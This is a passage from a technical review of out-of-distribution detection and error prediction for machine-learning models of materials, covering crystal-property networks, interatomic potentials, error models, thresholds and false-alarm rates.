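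People who applied these methods in other fields could therefore expect AUROCs of roughly 0.7 to 0.95, with some failures. In materials science, they got much lower AUROCs.

### Near-chance detection on materials

Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *MOOD*, tested 15 post-hoc detectors on networks that each predict one property of a crystal. The five properties were refractive index, shear modulus (resistance to a change of shape), bulk modulus (resistance to uniform compression), the highest vibration frequency of the crystal lattice, and the formation energy of perovskites, a family of crystals with the formula ABX₃. For each property they trained four kinds of graph network, which represent atoms as points joined to their neighbours. The embeddings had 64 to 256 entries.

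Yu and colleagues created shifts with 15 yes-or-no rules. Six rules concern composition, such as whether a material contains oxygen or a halogen, and nine concern crystal structure, such as whether the crystal is cubic. Each rule splits the dataset into two groups. The larger group supplied the training data and the familiar test data, and the smaller group supplied the OOD data. After dropping groups with fewer than 50 materials, they had 264 combinations of property, network and rule. They trained the networks with three different random seeds and averaged the results.

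These shifts are easy to detect from the input itself. For example, a program that checks the chemical formula for oxygen would have an AUROC of 1 on the oxygen rule. But a detector that reads only the embedding is limited to the information the network has kept.

Every detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. The means ranged from 0.496 to 0.531, as the selection below shows.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Settings above 0.55 (%) |
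|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.531 | 13.5 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.526 | 13.1 |
| Normalising flow | 0.520 | 9.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance in a Gaussian mixture | 0.513 | 8.5 |
| kNN distance, k = 20 | 0.512 | 10.4 |
| kNN distance, k = 50 | 0.508 | 9.3 |
| Isolation forest | 0.502 | 7.4 |

The cosine detector, which performed best, finds the training embedding with the most similar direction. For normalised embeddings, this gives the same ranking as the distance to the nearest neighbour, so the detector is equivalent to kNN with k = 1. A larger k gave worse results, perhaps because many materials have only a few close matches in the training data.

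The scores were still somewhat related to the errors. Yu and colleagues measured how well a user can remove bad predictions by rejecting the materials with the highest scores, on a scale where 0 is no better than rejecting at random and 1 means rejecting the worst predictions first. Eight detectors averaged between 0.14 and 0.37. A score can therefore help a user avoid some bad predictions even if it is nearly useless for telling whether a material belongs to the held-out group.

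### Failures of the detector and failures of the embedding

To find out why detection failed, Yu and colleagues trained two probes on each set of embeddings, one linear and one a small neural network. They used materials labelled familiar or OOD for training and other materials for testing. The two probes gave very similar results, so a lack of flexibility in the linear probe doesn't explain its results.

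Yu and colleagues then sorted the five properties into two groups. They call a property a method bottleneck if the linear probe's average AUROC is at least 0.55 and exceeds the average of the 15 detectors by at least 0.05, which means that the embedding contains information the detectors don't use. They call it an encoder bottleneck if the probe's average is below 0.55, which means that the embedding doesn't contain the information in a form the probe can find.

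| Property | Materials | Linear probe | Average detector | Best detector | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refractive index | 4,764 | 0.599 | 0.522 | 0.569 | detector fails |
| Shear modulus | 10,987 | 0.600 | 0.524 | 0.560 | detector fails |
| Bulk modulus | 10,987 | 0.494 | 0.504 | 0.505 | embedding fails |
| Perovskite formation energy | 18,928 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.502 | embedding fails |
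| Highest vibration frequency | 1,265 | 0.499 | 0.502 | 0.506 | embedding fails |

The first two labels depend on which detector the probe is compared with. The probe's lead shrinks to 0.031 for refractive index and 0.040 for shear modulus when the comparison is with the cosine detector instead of the average detector. Both leads are below the cutoff, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels would change to "mixed". The stricter comparison is more relevant because a user would choose the best detector, not the average one.

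Results also differ widely between settings, which the averages don't show. Yu and colleagues compared each linear probe with 100 probes trained on shuffled labels. The real probe beat all 100 in only 16 of the 56 settings for refractive index and 16 of the 60 for shear modulus. If both methods were exactly at chance in the other 44 shear settings, the probe would average about 0.88 and the cosine detector about 0.73 in the 16 shear settings where the probe beat all 100, and "near chance" would be a misleading description of detection there.

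### Shifts that do not harm the predictions

A missed shift matters less if the network predicts the new materials well. The average error was higher on the held-out materials than on familiar ones in only 153 of the 264 settings. In some of the others, the held-out materials were much easier to predict. For example, ALIGNN, the most accurate of the four networks on most of the properties, was trained to predict refractive index without any perovskites in its training data. Its error was 0.16 on perovskites and 0.50 on familiar materials.

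Harmless groups do not explain the whole result, because the cosine detector's average on the 153 settings was still only 0.549. But some of the increases in error were tiny, such as ALIGNN's increase of less than 1% for the bulk modulus of cubic crystals.

Yu and colleagues found that detection was better where error increased more. In the 153 settings, each doubling of the ratio of OOD error to familiar error was associated with a rise in AUROC of about 0.18 for the cosine detector and 0.09 for the mixture-based distance. The ratio accounted for 45% of the variation in the cosine detector's AUROC. This is encouraging for users who care mainly about errors, but they can't use the ratio to predict whether a detector will work, because calculating it requires the true properties of the OOD materials.

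### Opposite diagnoses for bulk and shear modulus

The bulk and shear modulus datasets have the same number of materials and come from the same collection of elastic properties, and Yu and colleagues applied the same 15 rules to both. Yet the probe found a signal in the shear embeddings but not in the bulk embeddings.

They argue that shear modulus depends on the directions of the bonds, so the network has to keep information about the crystal's symmetry. Bulk modulus depends mostly on density and average bond stiffness, so the network can discard the details of composition and structure. This explanation applies the feature-collapse argument to materials. Although plausible in general, it fits the detailed results poorly. It implies that the symmetry rules should be the easiest to detect for shear modulus, but the strongest probe results came from the oxygen and halogen rules, and the high-symmetry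 rule was among the weakest.

A more serious problem is that the bulk modulus itself carries information about composition. Halides tend to be soft, and sodium chloride has a bulk modulus of about 25 GPa, compared with about 160 GPa for magnesium oxide. A network that predicts bulk modulus accurately must predict low values for many halides, and it computes those predictions from the embedding. If the predictions for halides were on average one standard deviation lower than for other materials, they alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.76. A probe could perform at chance only if the two groups had nearly the same distribution of predicted values, which is hard to reconcile with an accurate network.

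The errors are puzzling too. The table gives ALIGNN's average error in the base-10 logarithm of each modulus.

| Rule | Shear, familiar | Shear, OOD | Bulk, familiar | Bulk, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a halogen | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.060 | 0.059 |
| Contains oxygen | 0.071 | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| Cubic | 0.068 | 0.119 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| High symmetry | 0.083 | 0.081 | 0.063 | 0.064 |

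Holding out halides nearly quadrupled the error for shear modulus but left the error for bulk modulus unchanged. Yu and colleagues define the rules in the last two rows by the same range of symmetry groups, so the results should differ only through randomness in training. The results match for bulk modulus, but for shear modulus the error rose by 75% under one rule and fell slightly under the other.

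The perovskite results show the opposite anomaly. For two of the four networks, the errors under the nitrogen and oxygen rules are identical to four decimal places, on both familiar and OOD materials. The rules select different materials, so separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce matching errors.

One possible explanation is a fault in the data processing, such as embeddings paired with the wrong materials. If the "OOD" embeddings for bulk modulus belonged to an ordinary mixture of materials, both the probes and the detectors would perform at chance, and the errors would be equal in the two groups. Such a fault would also exaggerate the link between detection and error growth, because the affected settings would show neither. It would not obviously explain the results for vibration frequencies, where the error rose by about half under the halogen rule in some networks while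 the probe stayed at chance.

Anyone can check the pairing using the *MOOD* data release, which lists the materials in each group and stores the true property values with each embedding. If the stored values don't match those of the listed materials, the pairing is wrong. Until someone checks, the claim that three of the five types of embedding contain no usable signal is doubtful, and so is the detectors' overall average.

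Yu and colleagues also tried three ways of splitting the data by clusters of materials instead of fixed rules. The kNN and Mahalanobis detectors again stayed within about 0.05 of chance. But this test covered only refractive index and shear modulus, and in four of the six combinations of property and splitting method, the error rose only slightly or fell.

### Why a single alloy gave near-perfect scores

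The results on Ni₃Al and on MatBench, the source of all five of Yu and colleagues' datasets, can both be right because the tests differ in several ways. The most important difference is probably the breadth of the training data. The Ni₃Al training set contained one crystal at three temperatures, whereas the largest MatBench sets contain thousands of different compounds.

*Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification*, a study of tungsten by Shuang and colleagues, shows how much the breadth of the training data can matter. In the first test, an ensemble of six potentials trained on crystals and simple defects flagged about 84% of the new, more complex structures by the spread in predicted forces. In the second test, the training data were 30 deformed crystals and 30 small tungsten spheres surrounded by vacuum. The ensemble flagged only 0.076% of the test structures,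 although none resembled either group.

The failure came from the threshold, which Shuang and colleagues set at Q₃ + 1.5(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the values below which a quarter and three quarters of the training errors fall. Suppose half of the training atoms, those in deformed crystals, have errors of about 0.0001 eV/Å, and the other half, near the surfaces of the spheres, have errors of about 0.1 eV/Å. Then Q₁ is 0.0001, Q₃ is 0.1, and the threshold is about 0.25. A new structure with a spread of 0.05 passes, although that is 500 times the typical error in a deformed crystal.

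Mixed training data can also lower the AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, by making some familiar inputs score higher than OOD inputs. If half of the familiar inputs score 0.0001, the other half score 0.1, and every OOD input scores 0.05, each OOD input scores higher than only half of the familiar ones, and the AUROC is 0.5. If the training data contained only the first half, the AUROC would be 1.

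The two tungsten tests differ in variety, but the second also has very little training data and more test structures. Still, a single-model score called the extrapolation grade showed the same decline. It measures how far an atom's descriptors reach beyond the most extreme atoms in the training data, and it flagged over 99% of the structures in the first test and 75% in the second. Shuang and colleagues improved the score by computing a separate grade for each group of similar training structures and keeping the lowest. On a model of fractured tungsten, the new version flagged many more atoms at the fracture surface, and those atoms had larger errors.

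Another difference is that detectors for a potential can score each atom separately, whereas Yu and colleagues used one embedding per material, taken just before the output, after the network had pooled the atoms. Pooling can cancel differences between atoms, as it did when Musielewicz and colleagues averaged embeddings over the atoms of their catalysts.

The training labels also affect how much detail the features retain. Each 32-atom structure has one energy and 96 force components, so the 480 Ni₃Al structures gave the network 46,560 numbers to fit. The shear modulus dataset has one number for each of its 10,987 materials. Forces change with small movements of nearby atoms, so a network that predicts them has to retain a detailed description of each atom's surroundings, while one that predicts a single property of the whole crystal can ignore much of that detail.

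No published comparison varies these factors one at a time. Yu and colleagues did not test ensembles or equivariant potentials such as MACE, and they note that results may differ for equivariant potentials. A direct test would be to train MACE on a broad collection of materials with the same 15 groups held out, then compare scores from atomic embeddings with scores from pooled embeddings. Running the same detectors on descriptors that training cannot change would show how much of the failure comes from the embedding.

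## Familiar inputs with wrong predictions

Networks also make large errors on inputs that closely resemble their training data. Distance and density scores miss these errors because the inputs are familiar. Some newer detectors therefore learn from the network's errors. These detectors often rank errors better on familiar inputs, but they can be less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

### When resemblance implies accuracy

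Anyone who treats a low distance score as a sign of accuracy assumes that the network predicts well wherever it has similar training examples. To see what this requires, let e(z) be the size of the error for an input with embedding z. Let z_i be the nearest training embedding and r the distance between the two. If the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

e(z) ≤ e(z_i) + L r.

A small r guarantees a small error only under two conditions. First, the network must have a small error on the nearest training example, so it must have fitted all of its training data well. Second, L must be moderate, which in practice means that the true value varies smoothly with the embedding. Feature collapse can violate the second condition, because no finite L exists if two inputs share an embedding but have different errors.

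Suppose L is 1 eV/Å per unit of distance. Atom A is 0.01 from a training atom with a force error of 0.30 eV/Å, so A's error is at least 0.29 eV/Å. Atom B is 0.10 from a training atom with an error of 0.02 eV/Å, so B's error is at most 0.12 eV/Å. B's kNN distance is ten times A's, but A's error is more than twice B's.

Training minimises the average error over the whole dataset, so errors can be large in some regions if they are small elsewhere. Dense regions count for more in this average, so their errors are often low, but some atomic environments are harder to fit than others. Adding structures of a badly fitted kind raises their density but may not remove the error, because the potential may be misspecified.

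### Dense regions with large errors

Huang and colleagues found such regions in HME21, a dataset with 37 elements and about 20,000 training structures. They trained a MACE potential on it, plotted the atoms' embeddings along the two directions of greatest variation, and coloured each atom by its force error. In the same kind of plot for Ni₃Al, denser regions had lower errors, so a density score could rank errors well without error data.

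In HME21, the densest region of oxygen atoms had slightly higher errors than a sparser region beside it. A dense region of calcium atoms also had relatively high errors. The kNN and GMM scores were low in both dense regions. The plots cover only two elements, and a two-dimensional projection can place distant atoms side by side, so the plots illustrate the problem but don't measure how common it is.

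In *Foundation interatomic potentials capture structural disorder in metallic glasses*, Massa, Leoni and colleagues (2026) report a similar pattern for an alloy of copper, zirconium and aluminium. They fine-tuned a large pre-trained MACE potential on 39,720 small, randomly generated crystal cells and tested it on 647 structures related to the glass. They estimated density by averaging the embeddings over the atoms of each structure, keeping the two main directions, and placing a small Gaussian on every training structure.

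Only four test structures fell below the density threshold. All four were strongly compressed and had the largest force errors in the test, between 0.32 and 0.36 eV/Å. Among the other 643, density poorly predicted the error, which depended mostly on how the researchers had generated the structure. Structures from a simplified model of the forces had errors of about 0.14 eV/Å, compared with around 0.1 eV/Å for other structures in well-covered regions.

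A density score based on more than two directions might have done better. The four extreme cases would also have been easy to find from the predicted energy alone, since their energies were about 2 eV per atom above those of most other structures.

### Predicting the error from the embedding

A developer can compute the error on every training example, because the reference values are available. Huang and colleagues used these errors to train a second, much smaller network, which takes an atom's embedding and predicts the potential's force error on that atom. One version, the error-size model, predicts the length of the force error, |ΔF|. The other, the signed model, predicts the error vector ΔF, and the length of the predicted vector is the score.

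Both versions also work for energy, in which case the small network produces one number per atom and the sum of these numbers is its prediction for the structure. Either version needs one pass through the potential, whereas the ensemble and dropout scores need five.

The table gives Spearman correlations between score and error on new structures from the training distribution, averaged over five repeats.

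| Score | Ni₃Al, forces | HME21, forces | Ni₃Al, energy | HME21, energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| Dropout | 0.87 | 0.68 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| GMM | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| kNN | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| Error-size model | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Signed model | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.26 |

For Ni₃Al forces, most of the methods did almost equally well. On HME21, the correlation fell to 0.54 for kNN and 0.64 for the GMM but stayed at 0.92 for the error-size model. All three use the same embeddings, so the embeddings contain information about errors that distance and density don't use. Some of this information may simply be which element each atom is. If the potential is much worse on some elements than on others, a score that returned each element's average training error would have a positive correlation. Huang and colleagues don't report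 such a baseline.

The energy correlations are much weaker. On HME21 none exceeds 0.30, and on three small organic molecules they range from −0.09 to 0.21. One likely reason is that a structure's energy error sums the errors of its atoms, and positive and negative errors partly cancel.

Chance also limits the correlation. Suppose each structure's error is drawn from a normal distribution, and the score is exactly that distribution's standard deviation. The score's rank correlation with the actual error is only about 0.2 if the standard deviation typically varies by a factor of 1.3 between structures, and about 0.7 if it typically varies by a factor of 3. Snapshots of one small molecule may all have similar standard deviations, in which case even a perfect score would have a low correlation.

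This doesn't explain the ensemble's result for Ni₃Al, because the signed model reached 0.87 on the same energies while the ensemble reached only 0.39. A high value for the signed model also suggests that the potential has a correctable fault. If a small network can predict the size and direction of an error, the user can subtract the predicted error and get a more accurate energy.

### Errors recorded during training

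Vita, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *LTAU-FF*, use errors from the whole course of training. Their method, loss trajectory analysis for uncertainty (LTAU), has three steps:

1. During training, record the force error on every training atom after each pass through the data.
2. After training, turn each atom's record into a histogram.
3. For a new atom, find the ten training atoms with the nearest embeddings and average their histograms.

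LTAU uses the mean of the averaged histogram as the predicted error, so it relies on the neighbours' recorded errors instead of assuming that those errors are small. However, it leaves out the term L r, because it weights all ten neighbours equally, however far away they are.

Vita and colleagues compared LTAU with an ensemble of ten networks on 3BPA, the flexible molecule that Zhu and colleagues used to test the GMM. A perfectly calibrated method has a miscalibration area of 0.

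| Test temperature | Correlation, ensemble | Correlation, LTAU | Miscalibration, ensemble | Miscalibration, LTAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| 600 K | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| 1,200 K | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

At 300 K, a familiar temperature, LTAU was much better calibrated than the ensemble. At 1,200 K it lost this advantage, and its correlation fell while the ensemble's hardly changed.

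On a varied set of carbon structures, LTAU ranked errors slightly better than the ensemble, with a Spearman correlation of 0.91 against 0.87. But it predicted no errors above about 1 eV/Å, even for atoms with far larger errors, because it averages recorded training errors and an average can't exceed the largest of them. Vita and colleagues found that the atoms with predictions at this limit were roughly those unusually far from their nearest training atom. A distance score can therefore show where LTAU's error predictions are no longer valid.

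Orb-v3, a family of general-purpose potentials from Orbital Materials, has a similar limit. Rhodes, Vandenhaute and colleagues (2025), in *Orb-v3*, added a confidence head, an output that sorts the expected force error on each atom into one of several bins. They trained it alongside the potential, using the potential's errors at the time, and blocked its training signal from changing the rest of the network. They capped these errors at 0.3 eV/Å to focus the head's training on the small errors typical of a finished potential. In their tests on crystals, small organic molecules and zeolites (porous minerals), the predicted bin rose with the average error.

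*Heterogeneous Ensemble Enables a Universal Uncertainty Metric for Atomistic Foundation Models* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested Orb's confidence output on more than a million inorganic structures. The confidence output had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the force error, as did the spread of predictions from eleven published potentials. Yet some structures with moderate confidence had errors above 10 eV/Å, over 30 times the limit used in training. Errors at the same confidence level differed by a factor of up to 100.

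The spread of the eleven potentials identified the worst errors more reliably. Liu and colleagues chose the number of potentials on the same test set, which somewhat favours the ensemble but doesn't affect the large errors they found at moderate Orb confidence. The equal correlations also show that rank correlation alone isn't enough for a user worried about rare, extreme errors.

### Sorting predictions into reliable and unreliable

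Mehdi and colleagues argue that predicting the size of an error is harder than necessary, because users mostly face a yes-or-no decision. Their method, PROBE, is the reliability classifier mentioned earlier. It uses the embeddings of all the atoms in a molecule, the predicted energy and the number of atoms to estimate the probability that the energy error is above the median error on the training data.

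They tested the classifier on AIMNet2, a potential for organic molecules containing up to 14 elements. The boundary between reliable and unreliable predictions was 1.64 kcal/mol. The test set had 3.76 million molecules that neither the potential nor the classifier had been trained on, and AIMNet2's predictions were reliable for 60% of them.

PROBE was right for 71.6% of these molecules. Always answering "reliable" was right for 60%, and the spread of four networks' predictions was right for 57.6%. But the cutoff for the spread was its median, which puts the ensemble at a disadvantage. This cutoff flags half of the molecules when only 40% are unreliable, so even a perfect ranking would be right for 90%, and a random score would be right for 50%. If the cutoff were high enough to flag nothing, the ensemble would match the 60% baseline.

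Counting each kind of error separately gives a fairer comparison. The following counts per 100 molecules are calculated from the published accuracies, the 60/40 split and PROBE's F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

| Method | Flagged | Unreliable predictions caught, out of 40 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "reliable" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spread of four networks, median cutoff | 50 | 24 | 26 |
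| PROBE | 37 | 24 | 13 |

The two detectors catch about the same number of unreliable predictions, but PROBE raises half as many false alarms. The unfavourable cutoff therefore lowers the ensemble's accuracy but doesn't explain PROBE's advantage.

The correlation between the ensemble's standard deviation and the error is only 0.229, and this value doesn't depend on any cutoff. The chance effect described for energies is unlikely to explain it, because the molecules' expected errors differ widely. Among the 10.8% of molecules that PROBE classified with at least 99% confidence, the average error was 0.58 kcal/mol for those classified as reliable and 13.14 kcal/mol for those classified as unreliable. More plausible causes are errors that all four networks share and the small size of the ensemble, since a standard deviation calculated from four values is typically off by about 40%.

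PROBE is most useful when its confidence is high. Its confidence was at least 90% for 24% of the molecules, and it classified 93.2% of those correctly. For the rest, the published figures imply an accuracy of only about 65%. With the same settings on a second potential, MACE-OFF23, it classified 80.5% of about 50,000 molecules correctly.

Reusing the training data could be a problem, since a potential's errors on it may be unusually small. Huang and colleagues leave this question open for their own models. In the two PROBE tests, 60% and 47% of new molecules had errors below the training median. Both shares would be far below 50% if the potentials had memorised their training data, because their errors on new molecules would then be much larger. Reuse therefore seems fairly harmless with these training sets of about a million molecules or more, but it could matter for a potential trained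 on a few hundred structures.

Mehdi and colleagues also used PROBE to choose new training data for AIMNet2. After two rounds of adding a million molecules each, the error fell by 16%, compared with 7% when they chose molecules by ensemble spread. They call this result suggestive because they ran each method once and did not compare either with random selection.

Their tests cover energies but not forces, and the test molecules were new but of familiar kinds. They expect PROBE to do worse on chemical environments missing from its training data. They propose training it on molecules made of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, then testing it on heavy halogens or transition metals.

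### Error models on new crystal phases

Huang and colleagues tested their error models on new kinds of structure, the held-out regimes of Ni₃Al. The error-size model, which was the best at ranking force errors on familiar HME21 structures, had an AUROC of only 0.82 on both new crystal phases. The GMM and kNN scores had AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00 on the same phases.

Part of this gap may be harmless. An ideal error predictor would give low scores to new-phase structures that the potential predicts well, so its AUROC for novelty could be below 1. The error-size model also ranked errors within the new phases about as well as the two embedding scores did, with average correlations of 0.82 and 0.78.

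The ensemble's instability is harder to excuse. On the cubic phase, its AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.25 across the five repeats. Since the average was 0.82 and AUROC cannot exceed 1, at least one repeat must have scored about 0.55 or lower, which is close to chance. The GMM and kNN scores were 1.00 in every repeat.

A possible cause is the structure of the error-size model, a small network of rectified linear units. These units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the network's output follows a straight line far from its training data. Suppose the potential's training errors fall steadily from 0.05 at an embedding of 0 to 0.01 at an embedding of 2. If the line continues, it reaches zero at 2.5. A new phase with embeddings near 4 then gets a score of almost zero, whatever its true error, although its distance to the nearest training example is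 about 2.

No training example determines the slope in that region, so it can differ between training runs, which would explain the variation between repeats. The error model is also a trained network, and it extrapolates from known errors just as the potential extrapolates from known energies.

The signed model did much better, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 1.00 on the two phases. Huang and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that reducing a force error to its length discards information that helps with detection. However, the signed model ranked force errors less well than the other version on every familiar dataset.

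### Using error and distance together

The two types of score complement each other because, in the inequality e(z) ≤ e(z_i) + L r, an error model estimates e(z_i) and a distance score measures r. A simple program can combine them by checking the distance first. If the distance exceeds a cutoff, the program flags the input whatever the predicted error. Otherwise it uses the predicted error. Vita and colleagues propose a distance cutoff of this kind for LTAU. Huang and colleagues did not test such a combination, but their results suggest that it would have detected both new phases of Ni₃Al while keeping the better ranking on familiar structures.

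The distance check should stay separate from the trained error model. If a developer added the distance as an input to the error model, the training data would contain mostly small distances, so the model would have little basis for predicting errors at large ones. A developer could get examples with large distances by training a potential without one crystal phase, then recording the distances and the potential's errors on that phase. The error model's predictions might still be wrong for a phase that differs in another way.

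Ryu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, tested a combination that uses ensemble disagreement instead of distance to choose which molecular structures to recalculate with DFT. Their error model uses 350 fixed descriptors, and they trained it on DFT results that the potentials had not used. They compared the methods on eight pairs of dataset and potential, using a scale where 0 is random selection and 1 is selection by the true error.

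| Score | Average over eight pairs |
|---|---|
| Error model with disagreement added | 0.83 |
| Error model | 0.81 |
| Disagreement among three potentials | 0.50 |
| Average distance to five nearest neighbours | 0.33 |

The error model's lead was largest where the dataset and the potentials used different versions of DFT. On one such dataset, the error model scored 0.82 to 0.89, while disagreement scored 0.14 to 0.24. Changing the reference method changes the correct answers, so predictions become wrong even for familiar inputs. All three potentials then tend to be wrong in the same way, so their disagreement stays low. In the two pairs with the most similar versions of DFT, adding disagreement to the error model raised its score by 0.07 and 0.11. In the other six pairs, it added 0.02 at most.

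The low score for distance is weaker evidence than it looks. Ryu and colleagues measured distance to the examples they used to fit the error model, not to the potentials' training data. They also split the molecules at random, so the test included no new regime where distance would have had an advantage. The error model also needs many labels. It reached 0.81 with 40% of the molecules labelled for fitting but only 0.54 with 2.5%, which is hardly better than disagreement, which needs no labels.

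## Thresholds, false alarms and cost

A program acts on a detector's score by comparing it with a threshold, which determines how many novel inputs the detector misses and how many familiar ones it flags by mistake. For an interatomic potential, each false alarm may trigger a DFT calculation, so a detector with a high AUROC can still be impractical if it raises too many false alarms.

### From a score to a decision

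The usual way to set a threshold is to score familiar inputs held out of training and choose a value that few of them exceed. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), a paper on detecting images altered to fool a classifier, gives an exact rule. Sort the n held-out scores from lowest to highest, choose an acceptable false-alarm rate α, and set the threshold τ to the score in position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 199 held-out scores and α = 5%, τ is the 190th score. A new familiar input is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, and ten of those places are above τ, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

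If k is larger than n, no finite threshold meets the target. A 5% false alarm rate therefore needs at least 19 held-out scores, and a 0.1% rate needs at least 999. The rule requires the old and new scores to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but successive frames of a simulation don't. Even when the condition holds, the rule limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any novel inputs.

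The active-learning procedure described earlier runs DFT when the score passes a threshold. It often needs a second, higher threshold, above which a structure is too far from the training data to be worth adding (Annevelink and Viswanathan, 2023, *Statistical methods for resolving poor uncertainty quantification in machine learning interatomic potentials*). *Uncertainty-biased molecular dynamics for learning uniformly accurate interatomic potentials* (Zaverkin, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2023) notes that DFT calculations often fail to converge on unphysical structures, which is a practical reason for stopping early.

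### When most alarms are false

Suppose 1% of inputs are novel, and a detector flags 95% of novel inputs and 5% of familiar ones. Out of 10,000 inputs, 100 are novel, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 familiar inputs, so only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are correct.

This detector is good by the usual measure, with an AUROC of 0.99 if the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. But the share of alarms that are real depends on how common novel inputs are, which AUROC doesn't take into account.

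| Share of inputs that are novel (%) | Share of alarms that are real (%) |
|---|---|
| 50 | 95 |
| 10 | 68 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.1 | 2 |

Raising the threshold makes a larger share of alarms real, but fewer novel inputs are detected. In the bell-curve example, raising it until the false-alarm rate falls to 1% lowers the detection rate from 95% to 83%. If 1% of inputs are novel, 46% of the alarms are then real.

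Whether 16% is acceptable depends on the application. At that rate, finding each novel structure takes about six DFT calculations, or roughly 60 core-hours at ten core-hours per calculation. That is little computation if a missed structure would ruin a long simulation, but a lot in a search through millions of candidate materials, especially if the network predicts most of the novel ones well.

### A thousand atoms at once

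A potential gives every atom a score, so a program that stops at the first score above a threshold is more likely to stop by mistake when there are more atoms. If each ordinary atom independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a frame of 1,000 ordinary atoms has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one false alarm.

Correlation between atoms' scores lowers this figure. Neighbouring atoms share much of their surroundings, so their scores tend to rise together. If the atoms behaved like 100 groups of ten whose members always crossed the threshold together, only 9.5% of frames would contain a false alarm. The average number of flagged atoms per frame would still be one, because the alarms would come in batches of ten.

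If the atoms are independent, keeping the false alarm rate at 5% per frame requires a rate of about 0.005% per atom. The Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the 1,000 atoms, gives almost the same number and works whether or not the atoms are correlated, though it is stricter than necessary when they are. By the rule above, a threshold this strict needs about 20,000 exchangeable calibration atoms.

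*Multivariate conformal uncertainty propagation in multitask atomistic simulation* (Fisher, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) studies the related problem of making intervals for many energies, forces and stresses hold at the same time. It compares Bonferroni-corrected boxes with ellipsoids based on the predicted correlations between the quantities. The ellipsoids often had a smaller volume for the same coverage, although this depends on good estimates of the correlations.

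A simpler solution for a detector is to calibrate on whole frames. The developer records the highest atomic score in each held-out frame and applies the rule to those maxima. This accounts for correlations between atoms, and a 5% false alarm rate per frame requires only 19 independent frames. However, the threshold is valid only for frames of the same size.

Long simulations further increase the number of false alarms. If the scores in a one-nanosecond simulation become independent after about a picosecond, the simulation contains about 1,000 independent frames. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame, about 50 of them would trigger unnecessary DFT calculations.

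### Mean, sum or maximum

Suppose ordinary atoms have scores with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and one strange atom has a score of 8. The table shows what happens if the ordinary scores are independent and normally distributed.

| Atoms | Mean score with the strange atom | Standard deviation of the mean | Typical highest ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.16 | 2.8 |
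| 1,000 | 2.006 | 0.016 | 3.6 |
| 100,000 | 2.00006 | 0.0016 | 4.2 |

The strange atom raises the mean by almost four standard deviations in the ten-atom structure. It raises the mean by only 0.006 among 1,000 atoms, which is well within the normal variation, so a threshold on the mean would miss it. A threshold on the sum would miss it too, and the sum suits only structures of the same size.

The maximum is 8 in all three structures, so the strange atom stands out in each one. For this reason, Zaverkin and colleagues use the highest atomic score to stop simulations, and *Benchmarking Chemically Scalable Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Large-Scale Simulations of Multicomponent Alloys* also scores a structure by its most uncertain atom. But the highest score among ordinary atoms also rises with the size of the structure, as the last column shows. A threshold of 3.5 would work well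 for structures of ten atoms but would flag most ordinary structures of 1,000 atoms.

Lortaraprasert, Charoenphakdee and colleagues found both effects in real potentials in *Does System Size Matter in Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials?* (2026). They trained ensembles on perfect Ni₃Al crystals and tested them on crystals with one missing atom. The mean force disagreement for the defective crystals was high in small cells and fell towards the value for perfect crystals as the cells grew. The maximum stayed roughly flat for the defective crystals but rose with size for the perfect ones, so the gap between a small defective cell and a perfect cell narrowed as the perfect cell grew.

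In tests with a single-network score, percentiles stopped separating the defective crystals from the perfect ones as the cell grew. The 80th and 90th percentiles failed by the time the cell had 256 atoms, and the 95th and 99th failed by around 1,000 to 2,000 atoms. The defect disturbs a fixed number of atoms, so in a large enough cell they all lie above any given percentile and no longer affect it.

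The high scores in large familiar structures were not just statistical noise, since in ice the most uncertain atom in a large cell had less familiar surroundings and a larger force error than the most uncertain atom in a small cell. Yet adding perfect Ni₃Al cells of up to 500 atoms to the training set hardly lowered the maximum uncertainty, whereas adding small cells with a missing atom lowered it substantially for defective crystals. Lortaraprasert and colleagues suspect that a few atoms can remain badly fitted because training minimises an average over all atoms.

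DFT time grows with roughly the cube of system size, so a 500-atom cell takes about seven times as long as a 256-atom one. The labels in these experiments came from other potentials, so this comparison is hypothetical, but it suggests that a program should not send every flagged large structure to DFT.

Lortaraprasert and colleagues also trained a small network to remove the effect of size from the scores. It flattened the scores of perfect crystals across sizes but made those of defective crystals fall as size increased, which narrowed the gap between the two that the detector needs. Until someone finds a better correction, separate thresholds for different sizes are safer than a single threshold.

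### Conformal prediction

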